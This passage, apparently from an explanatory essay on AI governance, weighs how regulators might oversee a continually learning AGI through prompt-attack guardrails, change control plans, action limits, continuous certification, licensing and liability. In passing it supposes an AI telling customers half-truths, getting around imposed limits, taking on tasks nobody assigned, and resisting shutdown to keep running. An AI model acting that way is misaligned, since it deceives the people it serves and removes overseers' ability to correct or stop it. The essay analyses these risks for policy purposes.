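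Vassilev recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails whenever they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. He wants to make new attacks too expensive for attackers. Developers of a brain-like AGI would also need to keep working on safety for as long as the system ran. But Vassilev's proof is about attacks through prompts, and values can drift without an attacker. The sales AI would have learned to tell half-truths even if attacking it had been too expensive for anyone to try.

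### Approving a range of changes to a general learner

A change control plan works for the stroke program because its maker can describe each change, test it before anyone relies on it, and tell when it falls outside the plan. Doctors can also find out later whether each patient had a stroke, so the maker can check the program's answers.

An AGI's developers couldn't write such a plan, because they don't know what concepts the AGI will invent. Even the changes they could list would be hard to assess in combination. If a plan named 20 possible changes, and each might or might not have happened, there would be more than a million (2²⁰) combinations.

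Testing each change before use also requires a gap between learning something and acting on it. Cursor has that gap with Composer, because it trains each new version separately and can test it before release. An AGI that learns from one customer and serves another a minute later has no such gap. Developers could create one by deploying only tested snapshots, but those snapshots could not learn on the job.

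General-purpose assistants already fit the EU's rules poorly. CERRE points out that they usually have no initial assessment for a particular purpose, so regulators have no baseline for judging later changes. If a company gives an assistant to all its staff and the personnel department starts using it to compare job applicants, it is unclear whether the company has created a high-risk hiring system. An agent might even take on such a task without anyone assigning it. The Act treats whoever changes a system's purpose in this way as its new provider, but that rule is hard to apply if the system changed its own purpose.

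Mathematics may also limit what regulators can verify. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) starts from results such as Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine whether every possible program will always behave safely. The paper argues that the same obstacle applies when someone tries to verify that a system will stay safe as it modifies itself, and also when a more capable AI does the verifying. It may still be possible to prove that one particular system is safe if engineers designed it to be easy to check, and a regulator could refuse to approve any system without such a proof, but nobody knows how to design a brain-like AGI that would allow one.

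Regulators could instead approve a range of actions. They could specify which computers an AGI may use, how much money it may spend and which decisions need a person's consent. Developers can list these limits without predicting what the AGI will learn. The limits would work only as long as the AGI could not get around them, and they would not stop it from misleading customers it was allowed to talk to.

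The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also suggests "continuous certification", in which regulators watch a system's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. Auditors would need lasting access to the system's weights, training data and the way it updates itself. The initiative suggests requiring developers to separate the parts of a system that learn from stable parts that produce safe behaviour. Experiments on language models suggest this separation would be difficult.

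### Licensing an AGI like a pilot or a doctor

Societies already approve one kind of general learner when they license people such as pilots and doctors, who keep learning throughout their careers. Nobody lists in advance what they may learn, but licensing bodies examine them, restrict what they may do and check them again later.

In the US, an airline captain must pass a flying check or complete simulator training every six months, and must also qualify for each type of aircraft. British doctors must renew their right to practise every five years, mainly on the basis of yearly appraisals. An AGI could similarly get a licence for bookkeeping and have to pass another examination before giving medical advice. It could also start under close supervision, as new doctors do.

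Periodic examination relies on people changing slowly. If an AGI learned at the speed Byrnes guesses, it would need an examination about every four and a half hours to be checked as often as a captain for the same amount of experience. For 1,000 copies, that would be about 5,500 examinations a day.

Even for people, it isn't clear how much repeated examination helps. Hayes and colleagues (2014) compared 105 doctors at US hospitals for veterans, some of whom had to renew their specialist certification while others held it for life. They found no significant difference on ten measures of care, but a study this small could have missed a modest benefit.

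These examinations also test skill much more than motives. An examiner can normally assume that a pilot wants to land safely, partly because the pilot is on the plane too. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot with a valid licence, who had hidden his mental illness from the airline, deliberately crashed his plane into the French Alps, killing himself and 149 others. Such cases are extremely rare among pilots, but nobody has enough experience with AGIs to judge how rare they would be among AGIs.

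Personal liability assumes that the licence holder has something to lose. If misconduct brings a benefit *G* and the chance of getting caught is *p*, a penalty *L* deters it only when

*pL* > *G*

A careless doctor can lose their career, and sometimes money or freedom. A fine would do little to deter an AGI that owned nothing and didn't want money. The threat of being switched off would deter it only if it wanted to keep running, which would also give it a reason to resist legitimate shutdown. Punishing one copy might not deter the others unless they cared what happened to it.

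The law could hold companies liable instead, which would give them a reason to watch their systems closely. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that it may be hard to tell whether harm came from the original training, later learning or both. If an AGI learned to mislead people while working for a customer, the developer and the customer could blame each other. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the largest disasters.
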